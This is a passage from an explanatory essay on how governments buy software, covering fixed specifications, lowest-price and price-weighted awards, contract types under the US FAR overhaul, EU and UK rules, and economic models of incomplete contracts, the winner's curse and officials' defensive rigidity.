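# Fixed specifications and lowest-price tenders: why governments get poorly suited software, and what this means for buying AI

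## How governments buy software: requirements, award rules and contracts

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and construction by governments. It makes up around 15% of the European Union's GDP, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*. Governments get much of their software this way. Steven Kelman, who ran US federal procurement policy from 1993 to 1997, noted in *Remaking Federal Procurement*, a working paper from the early 2000s, that most federal agencies contracted out the development of computer applications they depended on.

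Critics have long complained that officials specify everything the software must do before they have a vendor, award the contract to the lowest bidder, and then have to accept whatever meets the specification, even if its daily users cannot get their work done with it. The complaint matters more now that governments buy artificial intelligence under the same general rules. US federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

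### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a US federal agency wants to replace the software its caseworkers use to process benefit claims. GAO divides a purchase like this into pre-award, award and post-award phases.

Before awarding a contract, an agency works out what it needs, and its officials can ask vendors for advice. The *FAR Overhaul* is the new version of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US federal purchases. Part 15 encourages agencies to publish requests for information, which vendors answer on a non-binding basis, and to show vendors a draft of the call for bids.

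The next step is the requirements document. For the claims system, it might list several hundred requirements, such as that a caseworker must be able to find a claim by name and date of birth. The list is a fixed specification if the agency settles it before signing the contract and judges the finished system against it. The agency puts the list into a request for proposals, the formal call for bids, along with the contract terms and the factors that will decide the award. It must also state the factors' relative importance.

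A team of officials evaluates the vendors' proposals. Under Part 15, the team looks for deficiencies, meaning any part of an offer that fails a material requirement, and weaknesses, meaning flaws that raise the risk of the vendor failing to perform. The agency can pick a winner straight away or draw up a shortlist and negotiate. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15* (Koses, 2025) sets out the new rules for staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. They must negotiate with every responsible bidder on the shortlist, and may then continue negotiating with one bidder without doing the same for the rest. They can ask a bidder to clear up an ambiguity or a small mistake at any time before the award, but the bidder cannot use that exchange to repair a deficient offer.

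A losing bidder who thinks the agency broke the rules can file a bid protest, for instance with GAO, which decides these disputes in addition to its audit work. A timely protest normally delays the contract, and GAO has 100 days to decide it. GAO reviews whether the agency followed the law and its own published criteria, so an agency can win a protest and still get bad software.

After the award, the vendor builds and delivers the system, and the agency runs an acceptance test to determine whether the system meets the contract and the agency must pay. Suppose the contract requires that a caseworker can find a claim by name and date of birth. A system that takes the caseworker through nine screens to find the claim still passes that requirement.

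Congress may change the benefit formula halfway through the project, or the caseworkers may see the first version and point out that half their claims arrive without a date of birth. The agency then needs a change order, a priced amendment to the signed contract, and has to negotiate the price with a vendor that no longer faces competing bids.

Kelman argued that a government that contracts out work must be good at deciding what to buy and on what terms, choosing the supplier, and managing the contract. The US reforms of the 1990s loosened the rules on the first two but left contract management mostly unchanged.

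### Three choices that critics run together

The agency in this example decided how much to specify in advance, how to choose among the bidders, and how to pay. It could have made each of these decisions differently.

A fixed-price contract pays an agreed sum for an agreed result, so if the work costs more than the vendor expected, the vendor takes the loss. A time-and-materials contract pays for hours worked at agreed rates, and the scope can change along the way. A cost-reimbursement contract (economists call it cost-plus) repays the vendor's allowable costs up to a ceiling, usually with a fee on top. The vendor can exceed the ceiling only at its own risk or with the agency's approval. US federal law bars agencies from setting the fee as a percentage of whatever the vendor ends up spending, an arrangement that would let the vendor earn more by spending more.

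Agencies can combine these choices fairly freely. An agency can write a rigid specification and still hire the best team instead of the cheapest one. It can also leave the scope open, pay by the hour, and give the work to the bidder with the lowest hourly rate.

Requirements, award rules and contract types do affect each other, though. Under Part 16 of the *FAR Overhaul*, which covers contract types, a firm fixed price suits purchases with "clearly defined functional or detailed specifications". Officials may use cost-reimbursement only when they cannot define the requirements well enough for a fixed price, or cannot estimate the costs accurately enough. An agency that wants a fixed price therefore has a reason to write more detailed specifications, and in practice the two are often used together. When a claims system with 800 requirements, a fixed price and a low winning bid turns out badly,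 it is impossible to tell from the failure alone which of the three caused it.

### How the award rule picks the winner

Suppose two bids come in for the claims system. Bid A costs 10 million and the evaluators give it 60 points out of 100 for quality. Bid B costs 14 million and gets 90.

Under a lowest-bid award, the contract goes to the cheapest bid that meets the minimum requirements. If both bids meet them, A wins, and B's extra 30 points don't affect the result. If the agency had set the minimum at 70 points, A would drop out and B would win at 14 million. Anything the agency cares about other than price can affect the award only if it is in the minimum requirements, so an agency that must buy on price has another reason to write a long specification.

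A price-weighted award scores each bid on price and quality, then combines the two scores using set weights. One common formula for the price score divides the lowest price by the bid's own price and multiplies by 100, so the cheapest bid scores 100. B's price score is 10 / 14 × 100, or about 71.4.

| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 million | 14 million |
| Price score | 100 | 71.4 |
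| Quality score | 60 | 90 |
| Total with price at 30% | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = **72** | 0.3 × 71.4 + 0.7 × 90 = **84** |
| Total with price at 70% | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = **88** | 0.7 × 71.4 + 0.3 × 90 = **77** |

B wins by 84 to 72 if price counts for 30% of the score, but A wins by 88 to 77 if it counts for 70%. A overtakes B when the weight on price passes roughly 51%, and officials must set this weight before they see any bids.

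Under this formula, a bid with no chance of winning can change which bid wins, because every price score depends on the lowest price. With a 55% weight on price, A beats B by 82 to 80. If a third bidder offers a price of 8 million and gets a quality score of 20, its total is only 64, but its low price reduces the price scores of both A and B. A's falls by more, so B now wins by 71.9 to 71.0.

When evaluators score bids for custom software, the software does not exist yet. They grade the proposal, the vendor's staff and its record on earlier jobs, so B's 90 points for quality are a prediction of how good the software will be.

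US federal agencies do not have to use a formula. Under Part 15's tradeoff approach, an official compares the bids and may choose a more expensive one if its expected benefits merit the extra cost. In this example, the official would decide whether B's better proposal is worth 4 million more. The agency must still announce beforehand the relative importance of each factor, and whether the non-price factors together matter significantly more than price, about the same, or significantly less. The rewrite also describes an approach in which the agency picks the best-rated proposal, provided its price is fair and reasonable.

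### The rules in late 2026

The United States has two versions of its rulebook in use at once. A presidential order of April 2025 told officials to cut the FAR to what statute requires or sound buying needs. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, then posted new model text for each part, and agencies adopted it through formal permissions to depart from the old text. GSA's staff have followed the new Part 15 since 3 November 2025, under the memo from Koses. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), by the Washington law firm Wiley, reports that virtually all federal agencies have adopted the new texts. Making these texts permanent regulation is taking longer. In June 2026 the White House budget office, OMB (2026), announced the first of three batches of proposed rules. By late September the Council had issued eight of the 12 proposed rules it plans,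 with no date for final versions.

On lowest-bid awards the two versions hardly differ. The federal term is "lowest price technically acceptable". Congress restricted the method in a 2018 defense act, and DoD, GSA, and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2021), a final rule, wrote the limits into the FAR from February 2021. The codified text, *15.101-2 Lowest price technically acceptable source selection process* (2026), sets six conditions, and the agency must meet all of them:

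- It can describe its minimum requirements comprehensively and clearly.
- It would gain little or nothing from a proposal that exceeds them.
- Comparing the technical proposals takes little or no subjective judgment.
- It is highly confident that reading all of them would turn up nothing else of value.
- The lowest price reflects the total cost, including operation and support.
- The contracting officer records the justification in the file.

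An order for 5,000 licenses of a standard product could meet these conditions. A custom claims system probably could not, since the second condition alone would require the agency to place no more value on software that works well for caseworkers than on software that barely works. The same text requires officials to avoid the method "to the maximum extent practicable" when they are mainly buying information technology services. This is not a ban, and it exempts the Defense Department, although Congress had put similar limits on that department in an earlier act. States and cities have their own purchasing laws and are not bound by the FAR.

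On payment, US policy has moved the other way. Executive Order 14402, published as the White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), made fixed-price contracts the default in April 2026. It argues that cost-reimbursement gives vendors little reason to control costs and lets agencies leave deliverables poorly defined, and it cites about $120 billion committed to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal year 2024. Contracting officers must now justify any other contract type in writing. The agency head must also approve large contracts of these other types, above thresholds that range from $10 million at most civilian agencies to $100 million at the Defense Department. Research and development and emergencies are exempt from that approval.

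*Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) applies the approval rule to calls for bids from 15 July 2026 and to existing contracts with at least 18 months left to run. It also covers contracts that pay a fixed sum for an agreed amount of effort, which agencies could otherwise have used to avoid the rule. Unless an exception applies, a civilian agency that wants to pay a software team by the hour for $12 million of work, and decide the details as it goes, needs a political appointee's approval first. The federal government thus discourages lowest-bid awards for IT services but steers the same purchases toward a form of payment that works best with a detailed specification.

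In the European Union, Directive 2014/24/EU still governs most public purchases. It directs buyers to choose the "most economically advantageous tender", but lets them identify that tender by price alone unless their own country forbids it. The Commission proposed a replacement on 9 September 2026. According to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* (2026), a single regulation would replace the three main directives and apply directly in every member state. The best ratio of price to quality would become the default basis for awards, with a minimum weight of 30% for quality, as Politis' *EU Proposes Overhaul of Public Procurement Rules* reported. A buyer who gave quality only the minimum would weight price at 70%, the weighting at which the cheap bid A wins. The law firm Loyens & Loeff, in *From three Directives to one Regulation*, called the proposal "radical in form,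 if incremental in places in substance". The proposal is not yet law, and the EU institutions aim to finish negotiating in the last quarter of 2027, according to the briefing *Public Procurement Act* (2026).

The United Kingdom replaced its EU-derived rules with the Procurement Act 2023, which has applied to most new purchases in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 24 February 2025. Buyers there now award contracts to the "most advantageous tender". The government dropped "economically" from the old phrase, "most economically advantageous tender", to signal that price need not dominate. Each buyer still sets its own criteria and weights.

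India stays closest to the lowest-bid award. Under the General Financial Rules of 2017, ministries normally buy from the lowest bidder who meets the requirements, whom officials call L1. When they hire consultants, they can weigh quality against cost. In October 2021 the finance ministry extended that option to construction and non-consulting services, provided the competent authority first declares the purchase to be quality-oriented. It capped the weight of quality at 30%, the same figure proposed in Brussels as a minimum.

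### How common lowest-bid awards are

More than 60% of public contracts in the EU go to the cheapest offer, according to *Public procurement to focus on long-term value, instead of short-term price tag* (2026) by ECOS, an environmental group that campaigns for quality criteria. The figure covers contracts of every kind and counts each one equally, whatever its value. A comparable figure for software alone is hard to find. The share is probably lower for custom software, because its quality varies so much between vendors and because rules like the American ones single it out, but this is an inference from the rules.

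Written rules can be a poor guide to what buyers do. Looking back at the US system of the early 1990s, Kelman pointed out that officials commonly bought from the low bidder even though no law or regulation required it. They had absorbed the practice as an informal rule. Because such habits don't depend on regulation, they could continue even after a regulation discourages them.

Price can also decide an award when quality formally carries more weight. In the example above, B won comfortably with price weighted at 30%, because the evaluators scored its quality 30 points higher than A's. Evaluators who are unsure, or who worry about defending their scores in a protest, may well give closer scores. If A scores 80 for quality and B scores 85, with price still weighted at 30%, A wins by 86 to 81.

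## Contract theory: what vendors do with a fixed specification and a low price

Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves open what should happen in some situations that matter. Nearly every contract for custom software is incomplete, and so are most contracts for roads and buildings, which economists have studied far more closely. Their models include four reasons why a competent vendor, breaking no rule, might deliver a poor system under a fixed specification and a low price. One reason applies when the vendor has misjudged the job and another when the vendor understands it better than the buyer, so a failed project that fits one explanation may contradict another.

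### What a fuller specification costs

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, modelled a buyer who must decide before work starts how complete a design to write and how to pay. Each step toward a complete design costs more on a complex project than on a simple one. The design may still turn out wrong, however much the buyer spends on it.

The buyer then chooses between a fixed price and cost-plus. A vendor on a fixed price keeps what it saves, so it finds cheaper ways to do the work. But if the design needs changing, the two sides have to agree on a new price, and by then the vendor knows what the change will cost and the buyer doesn't. Haggling over the price uses up part of the project's value. Under cost-plus, the vendor makes the change and bills the buyer for it, without negotiating a new price.

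Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, condensed the model into a single expression. Leaving aside the number of bidders, the buyer's expected gain is

τv + (1 − τ)v(y) − c(y) − d(τ, T)

where:

- τ is the probability that the design covers whatever comes up
- v is the value of the finished project if it does
- v(y) is the lower value if the design needs changing, which depends on the form of payment, y
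- c(y) is the cost of the work
- d(τ, T) is the cost of writing a design that complete for a project of complexity T

A fixed price lowers the project's cost, c(y), because the vendor economises, but it also lowers the project's value, v(y), because of haggling. The better form of payment depends on which effect is larger.

Take the claims system again, with invented figures. It is worth 20 million to the agency if the specification holds. If the specification needs changing, the system is worth 18 million under cost-plus and only 12 million under a fixed price. The work costs 12 million under cost-plus and 10 million under a fixed price. Before subtracting the cost of writing the specification, the agency can expect to gain:

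| Chance that the specification holds | Fixed price | Cost-plus |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | **9.2 million** | 7.8 million |
| 60% | 6.8 million | **7.2 million** |

The two forms of payment are equally good for the agency when the chance is two in three. Suppose the agency could raise the chance from 60% to 90% by writing a fuller specification. For a simple system this might cost another 0.5 million, so the agency should pay for it and fix the price. For a complex system it might cost 3 million, but the improvement is worth only 2.4 million even under a fixed price, so the agency should stop at 60% and choose cost-plus. Bajari and Tadelis use this reasoning to reach their main result, that cost-plus suits complex projects better.

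In the table, the fuller specification is worth 2.4 million to an agency that has fixed the price and 0.6 million to one that pays the vendor's costs. An agency that fixes the price therefore has more reason to write a long specification.

The White House's complaints about cost-reimbursement, weak cost control and vague deliverables, both hold in this model. But the agency with the complex system defines it loosely because a full definition would cost more than it is worth, and an order to use fixed prices does not reduce that cost. *Incentive versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2000), an earlier version of the paper, went further and concluded that buyers do better to produce more complex products in-house.

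The model covers only failures that someone notices and wants to fix, such as when a new benefit formula forces the agency to reopen the contract. It doesn't cover a system that takes nine screens to find a claim but passes its acceptance test, because the two sides then have nothing to renegotiate.

### Quality outside the specification

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when someone has several tasks and the person paying can measure only some of them. If effort on one task leaves less for the others, strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. An employer can then do better by paying a flat wage, even when good measures of output are available, provided the employee will do a reasonable amount of the unmeasured work without a bonus.

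Unlike an employee on a flat wage, who gains nothing by skimping, a vendor on a fixed price keeps every dollar it doesn't spend. The acceptance test prevents the vendor from cutting the features it covers, but no others. The multitask model is therefore an argument against fixed prices wherever much of the quality is hard to measure.

People in the building trade seem to agree. Bajari and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which Ibbs and colleagues surveyed buyers and contractors on 36 building projects. Respondents reported that fixed-price contracts gave weaker incentives for quality and caused more adversarial relationships, but took less administration by the buyer. There is some protection against skimping, because most owners require a performance bond, which makes a bonding company liable, up to the amount of the bid, if the contractor fails to build according to the plans. Bonding companies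 don't want to back contractors who cut corners. This protects the quality described in the plans, but a bond on the claims system would pay nothing for the nine screens.

In the multitask model, a single vendor decides where to put its effort. Vendors also differ, and competition on price can lead an agency to hire the wrong one before any work starts. Suppose the features listed in the claims specification cost 7 million to build. Making the system easy to use costs another 2 million and is worth 6 million to the caseworkers, but it isn't in the specification because nobody found a way to write it as a requirement. Vendor C plans to build only the listed features, so it can bid 7 million. Vendor D also plans for ease of use, so it must bid at least 9 million. C wins under a lowest-bid award and meets every requirement. The agency saves 2 million but forgoes 6 million of benefit, which leaves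 it 4 million worse off than if it had hired D.

D can describe its plans in its proposal, but C can write the same words without intending to do the work, and the agency cannot hold either vendor to what it wrote. A price-weighted award helps D only if the evaluators can tell which vendor means it. Otherwise, it makes sense for D to drop the extra work and bid 7 million next time.

*Optimal Procurement Mechanisms* (Manelli and Vincent, 1992) studies the general form of this problem, in which each seller knows the quality of what it will supply, the buyer doesn't, and higher quality costs more. It finds that awarding the contract to the lowest sealed bid typically gets the buyer the lowest quality on offer. *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2023) adds that the buyer may well do worse as the number of bidders grows. If ten vendors bid for the claims system,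 at least one is very likely to resemble C.

The published version, *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms* (Manelli and Vincent, 1995), shows that the buyer often does best to put the possible suppliers in some order and make each a take-it-or-leave-it offer until one accepts. Suppose, in the example, that a system with only the listed features is worth 10 million to the agency, and one that is also easy to use is worth 16 million. A lowest-bid contest with at least two vendors like C gets the agency a 10 million system for about 7 million, a gain of 3 million. If the agency instead offered 9 million to a vendor chosen at random, either kind of vendor would accept. If half of all vendors are like D, the agency pays 9 million for a system worth 13 million on average and gains 4 million. The offer gains the agency more than the contest as long as more than a third of vendors are like D.

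Lopomo and colleagues found that a floor price offers a middle course between pure competition and no competition. Vendors may not bid below the floor, and if several bid exactly that price, a lottery decides between them. In a case with two suppliers whose costs lie between 0 and 1 and whose quality rises with cost, a floor at p gives the buyer an expected gain of 1/3 + p³(1 − p)/3. The gain is about 0.33 with no floor or with a floor so high that the lottery decides everything, and about 0.37 with a floor of 0.75. In *Optimal Procurement Design*, Zhang (2025) extended the result to a wider range of cases, in which the buyer may need to forbid bids in several separate price ranges, wherever competition would do the most harm to quality. Zhang gives the stability of custom software as an example of quality that a buyer may learn only long after signing.

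These results depend on each vendor's quality being fixed, so if the agency pays C 9 million, C keeps the extra 2 million and still delivers nine screens. The results also describe a single purchase. Albano, Cesi and Iozzi (2017), in *Teaching an Old Dog a New Trick*, showed that a buyer who repeats the same auction can obtain quality it could never prove in court by using the reserve price (the most it is willing to pay) strategically, because a vendor that expects to bid again has future profits to lose.

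### The bidder who underestimated the most

C and D know what their work will cost. Real software vendors often don't, and a buyer who picks the cheapest bid is likely to pick someone who has underestimated the job. This is the winner's curse. Jørgensen, in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, gives a formula for its expected size:

expected underestimate = (1 − r × s) × (1 − w)

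Here r is the correlation between the effort vendors estimate and the effort they would actually need, s is the standard deviation of actual effort divided by that of the estimates, and w is the chosen vendor's estimate as a share of the average estimate. In Jørgensen's example, r is 0.6, s is 0.5 because estimates vary twice as much as actual effort, and w is 0.5 because the client picks a bid at half the average. The result is (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.5), or 35%.

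To see where this comes from, suppose that vendors estimate the claims system at 100 person-months on average, that this average is right, and that the winner estimates 50. Multiplying r by s gives 0.3, so only 30% of any gap between one vendor's estimate and the average reflects a real difference in how much work that vendor will need. The other 70% is error. The winner is therefore probably a little more efficient than its rivals, and will need about 85 person-months. Since it planned for 50, it is short by 35, which is 35% of the average estimate and 70% of its own budget.

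The vendors in this example are right on average, so the error comes entirely from choosing a low estimate. If vendors as a group also estimate 30% too low, Jørgensen adds the two effects and expects a 65% underestimate.

The size of the curse depends heavily on r, s and how far the winning bid is below the average. If r and s were both 0.9, a bid at half the average would mostly reflect real efficiency, and the expected underestimate would fall to 9.5%. With Jørgensen's original values and a winning bid at 90% of the average, it would be 7%. A slightly low bid is therefore only a weak warning, but a bid at half the average is a serious one if estimates are as noisy as in his example.

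The formula assumes that estimates and actual effort follow normal distributions. Jørgensen reports that it predicted overruns quite accurately when he tried it on a real data set. It also makes no adjustment for the safety margin that a vendor can add if it knows about the winner's curse. Most economic models of auctions assume that experienced bidders do something like this. But when a contract is awarded mainly on price, a vendor that adds a proper margin tends to lose to one that doesn't.

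According to Jørgensen, a fixed price makes all of this the vendor's problem when the contract describes the product exactly. Software contracts rarely do, because usability and many other aspects of quality are hard to specify. A vendor with 50 months of budget and 85 months of work has to save somewhere. It can't leave out listed features without failing the acceptance test, but it can skip trying out early versions with caseworkers, write code that will be expensive to maintain, and test only what the agency will test.

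In this way the winner's curse can turn a vendor like D into a vendor like C. D may have honestly planned for ease of use, but if it underestimated the cost of the listed features, it will cut ease of use first. Jørgensen notes that hope of further work from the same client may restrain it. In his data on small outsourced software jobs, low bids were associated with more failures, and part of the association remained among providers with similar records.

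### Low bids on flawed specifications

A vendor may also bid low because it has found a flaw in the specification that it expects to profit from. Bajari and colleagues describe a contractor who spots a flaw in the plans that its rivals miss, and that will lead to a change order worth $1 million in profit. The contractor can bid up to $1 million less than it otherwise would and still earn at least as much, so it will probably win even if it is not the most efficient builder.

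In the claims example, a vendor that has worked for the agency before might know that half the claims lack a date of birth. If it says so during the bidding, the agency corrects the search requirement and every bidder includes the correction in its price, but if it keeps quiet, it can sell the correction later as a change order.

The effect on the buyer depends on whether the other bidders have also seen the flaw. If they all have, competition will push each of them to cut its bid by the $1 million it expects to recover. The buyer then pays less at first and more later, for about the same total. A low bid followed by expensive change orders therefore doesn't prove that the buyer lost money.

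Highway contracts show how the details work, because they set a separate price for each item. Engineers publish an estimated quantity for every item, contractors bid a price per unit, and the lowest total wins. The state then pays largely according to the quantities used. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2007), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, give the example of a contractor who expects the job to need more asphalt and less sidewalk than the engineers think:

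| Item | Engineers' estimate | Contractor expects | Ordinary unit price | Skewed unit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt (tons) | 25,000 | 30,000 | $25.00 | $26.60 |
| Sidewalk (square yards) | 10,000 | 7,000 | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| Rumble strips | 50 | 50 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| **Total bid** | | | **$715,250** | **$715,250** |
| **Expected payment** | | | **$813,250** | **$833,250** |

Skewing the prices earns the contractor another $20,000 without changing the bid or the chance of winning. A time-and-materials contract for software could have the same weakness. If an agency compares bids using its own estimate of the hours for each role, a vendor that expects to need more hours from senior engineers than the agency estimated can quote a high rate for them and a low one for junior programmers.

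Caltrans, California's transportation department, limits the practice in its road contracts. It can reject bids with unusual unit prices, which it checks against reference prices. It may also renegotiate the price of any item that overruns its estimate by more than 25%.

Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis studied 414 paving contracts that Caltrans awarded in 1999 and 2000, with 1,938 bids from 271 contractors, to find out what changes to a contract cost. If the payment for a change were pure profit, a contractor that expected an extra dollar of it would lower its bid by a dollar. For certain kinds of change, contractors instead raised their bids by about two dollars for each extra dollar they expected, which makes sense only if those changes cost them more than they were paid for them.

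The three economists call this extra expense adaptation costs, which consist of disruption to the work and time spent on disputes about who should pay. One of the economists saw both while working on a road crew as a student. The crew was laying hot asphalt over an old concrete highway, and the heat made the sealant in the cracks burst through the new surface. Laborers had to clear thousands of cracks, mostly with hand tools, while trucks often waited an hour to unload. The contractor wanted to use machines, but the state's engineers insisted on the slower method, and the two sides had to renegotiate the payment at length.

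*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2014) puts adaptation costs at 7.5 to 14% of the winning bid. An earlier version from 2007 put the average at about 10%. Contractors' markups from private information and weak competition were much smaller than these costs.

In California paving, contractors generally foresaw the changes and included the expected cost of dealing with them in their bids, so the state paid for its incomplete plans from the start. Most of that money was wasted, and little of it became profit for contractors who had outwitted the state. But the paving study assumes that every contractor on a job has the same expectations about changes, so it cannot measure how often a bidder wins because it alone has spotted a flaw in the plans. That may be more common in software, where the vendor that built the old system often bids for the new one.

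### What private builders choose

Private owners can hire contractors however they like, so their habits offer a rough check on the theory. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis collected data on about 25,600 non-residential building projects in Northern California between 1995 and 2000:

| How the owner chose the contractor | Private projects | Public projects |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation with a chosen contractor | 43% | 1% |
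| Bids from invited contractors only | 37% | 0.2% |
| Bids from contractors who first qualified | 1% | 2% |
| Open bidding | 18% | 97% |

Private owners negotiated more often when the project was larger or involved more kinds of work, such as plumbing and electrical wiring. Negotiation also rose from about 40% of private projects in the mid-1990s to 48% in 1999, as the technology boom kept local contractors busy. Both patterns fit the model, in which complexity favours cost-plus contracts and a shortage of bidders makes an auction less useful. Owners who negotiated also tended to pick more experienced contractors.

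One argument for linking negotiation to cost-plus contracts is that bidding works badly for them. Contractors could compete on the fee, but the fee is a small part of the bill. An efficient contractor has plenty of other work and will want a high fee, so the lowest fee may come from the contractor with the highest costs. An owner who wants the flexibility of cost-plus therefore has to choose a contractor on reputation. Negotiating also lets the owner and contractor discuss the design before they settle it, whereas with sealed bids the owner learns little from a contractor beyond a price.

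These figures are limited evidence because the study had no data on how the buildings turned out or which form of contract each owner used. It relied on industry sources for the claim that most negotiated contracts are cost-plus. It measured complexity by value, floor area and the number of trades, so its measure of complexity is partly a measure of size. The study did check one alternative explanation, that few contractors can afford to compete for big jobs, but found that bigger projects attracted more bidders.

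Owners who built more often were more likely to use competitive bidding, which is harder to explain if open bidding is simply a mistake. The paper suggests that experienced owners are used to the paperwork. They may also have learned to write better plans, which would fit the theory just as well.

The public column mostly reflects the law, which required open bidding, so it is weak evidence of what officials would have preferred. The law has a purpose, because an official who overpays a friend loses the taxpayers' money, whereas a private owner would lose their own. Bajari and colleagues give a counterexample from software, in which California awarded Oracle a contract worth $95 million to $126 million for long-term database licenses without taking bids. Newspaper articles suggested that Oracle's political contributions and lobbying had influenced the decision, and that the deal was a poor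 one for the state. Bajari and colleagues still think that governments might do better to spend more on monitoring and let officials negotiate. *Public procurement design* (Tadelis, 2012) reviewed later studies of private buyers and also argued for giving public buyers more tools.

### Simple goods and custom software

The same models support fixed prices and open bidding for simple purchases, so defenders of these methods can accept nearly all of this. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis name pencils, photocopiers and simple book-keeping software as goods that are easy to describe and auction. If the description is complete, there is nothing to renegotiate and no unlisted quality for a vendor to cut, so more bidders mean lower prices. The auction theorists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer argued in 1996 that one extra serious bidder is worth more than any amount of bargaining power. Bajari, McMillan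 and Tadelis accept this for well-defined items whose price nobody will need to reopen. A government that negotiated individually over 5,000 licenses of a standard product would waste time and invite favouritism.

The models cannot show how large any of these effects are for custom software. The best measurement puts adaptation costs at 7.5 to 14% of the winning bid, but it comes from asphalt paving, where standard items have known prices and contractors know roughly what can go wrong. Software projects are much less standardized and predictable, which suggests higher adaptation costs, though the fact that programmers can change code without physical rework suggests the opposite.

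The case for cost-plus also depends on quantities that nobody has measured for government software. In the first example, the two forms of payment broke even when the specification had a two-in-three chance of holding. If haggling cost the agency 3 million instead of 6 million, the break-even chance would fall to one in three, and a fixed price would be the better choice for the complex system as well.

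All these models also assume that the buyer knows what it values and wants the best result for the money. Officials may have other motives for a rigid specification, such as wanting to be able to defend their decisions later. Caseworkers often can't say what they need until they have used an early version of the software. In the Bajari–Tadelis model, the buyer can improve the specification only by spending more on it before work starts. The model therefore can't be used to judge a method in which the vendor delivers a small piece, watches people use it and then revises the plan.

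The argument about vendors C and D assumes that a contract can't specify ease of use, which is only partly true for the claims system. The agency could require that, in a trial before acceptance, nine out of ten caseworkers find a claim within 30 seconds. C would then have to build something close to D's system or fail the test. Other qualities, such as how easily another vendor could take over the code in five years, are harder to test before payment. The more of a system's value an agency can turn into tests like the 30-second trial, the less it loses by buying on price.

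## Why officials write rigid requirements: theory, contract texts and officials' accounts

Outsiders can challenge an official's purchase even if it was honest. In 2010 a water district in Contra Costa County, California, took bids for work on a canal, and the apparent low bid was $756,000. JMB Construction, which had bid $852,000, objected that the low bidder's team included a subcontractor without the required certification. The district thought that subcontractor's part of the work hardly mattered, but still had to answer the objection.

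The economist Pablo Spiller named this hazard third-party opportunism in 2008. Losing bidders, political opponents and interest groups can all gain by discrediting a purchase, even a sound one. Voters and courts often can't tell an honest complaint from an opportunistic one, so officials have to treat every complaint as a threat. Choices based on judgment are the easiest to attack. An official can more easily defend choosing the cheapest bid that met 800 listed requirements than choosing a vendor because its team seemed better. Officials therefore protect themselves with detailed, inflexible contracts at the public's expense.

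*Political Contestability and Public Contracting* (Moszoro and Spiller, 2019) describes a Latin American forestry company that hired a contractor to build and maintain 60 kilometers of road. The contract was ten pages long, while comparable public contracts usually run to several hundred.

An earlier version of the paper, *Third-Party Opportunism and the Nature of Public Contracts* (Moszoro and Spiller, 2012), adds a reason why contracts that are detailed at signing are hard to change afterwards. Once a contract is specific, outsiders can call any agreed departure from it collusion. If the claims agency lets its vendor drop a useless report and fix the nine-screen search instead, a rival can say that the agency excused the vendor from work it owed.

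### The official's calculation

In the model, an official chooses the level of rigidity, R, that minimises

T₀ρ(R)τ(R) + K(R)

where:

- T₀ is what a successful challenge would cost the official, including damage to reputation or career
- ρ is the probability that someone brings a challenge
- τ is the probability that the challenge succeeds
- K is the cost of writing, carrying out and enforcing the contract, including the higher price that contractors charge for rigid terms

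A challenger acts only if the expected gain is larger than the cost of the challenge. Rigid terms make a challenge more expensive to bring and less likely to succeed, and both effects discourage challengers. Moszoro and Spiller illustrate this with a simulation. Its formulas give these figures, with costs in arbitrary units:

| | Low rigidity | High rigidity |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of bringing a challenge | 12 | 16 |
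| Chance that someone brings one | 49% | 10% |
| Chance that it then succeeds | 39% | 29% |
| Chance of a successful challenge | **19%** | **3%** |

Suppose the official buying the claims system considers a successful challenge as bad as losing 10 million, and rigid terms would add 1 million to the project's cost. Rigid terms reduce the expected loss from challenges by about 1.6 million, so the official should choose them. The official would prefer the flexible contract only if they put the loss from a successful challenge below about 6 million.

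This official cares about the extra 1 million as much as if it were their own. An official who cared less about it would choose rigid terms even sooner. But the model doesn't predict unlimited rigidity, because each increase costs more than the last.

The result also depends on how much of the gain the challenger keeps. A party that discredits its only rival keeps all of it, and so does a bidder who would be next in line for the contract. If the challenger kept only half, the chance of a challenge under low rigidity would fall from 49% to 6%, and the official would have little reason to fear one.

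The least convincing step is the assumption that extra clauses make a challenge less likely to succeed. In one of the paper's proofs, a court checks one clause at random and upholds the challenge if that clause is dubious. With 5 dubious clauses out of 50, the challenger has a 10% chance. Adding 50 harmless clauses cuts that to 5%. But if a tenth of the new clauses are dubious too, the chance stays at 10%, and a real challenger's lawyers will look for the dubious ones. A long list of evaluation criteria also gives an agency more chances to break its own rules, which is what GAO checks in a bid protest.

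Choosing on price avoids much of this danger because a price is hard to dispute. Moszoro and Spiller report that price was the only award criterion in 39% of Polish public tenders in 2002 and 91% in 2010. They suggest that audits became more frequent and complex after Poland joined the EU in 2004, so officials moved their quality demands into the specification and picked the winner on price alone. If so, officials were using fixed specifications and lowest-bid awards together to protect themselves. But the audits can't be the whole explanation, because the share had already reached 51% in 2003, before Poland joined.

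### Rigid terms in contract texts

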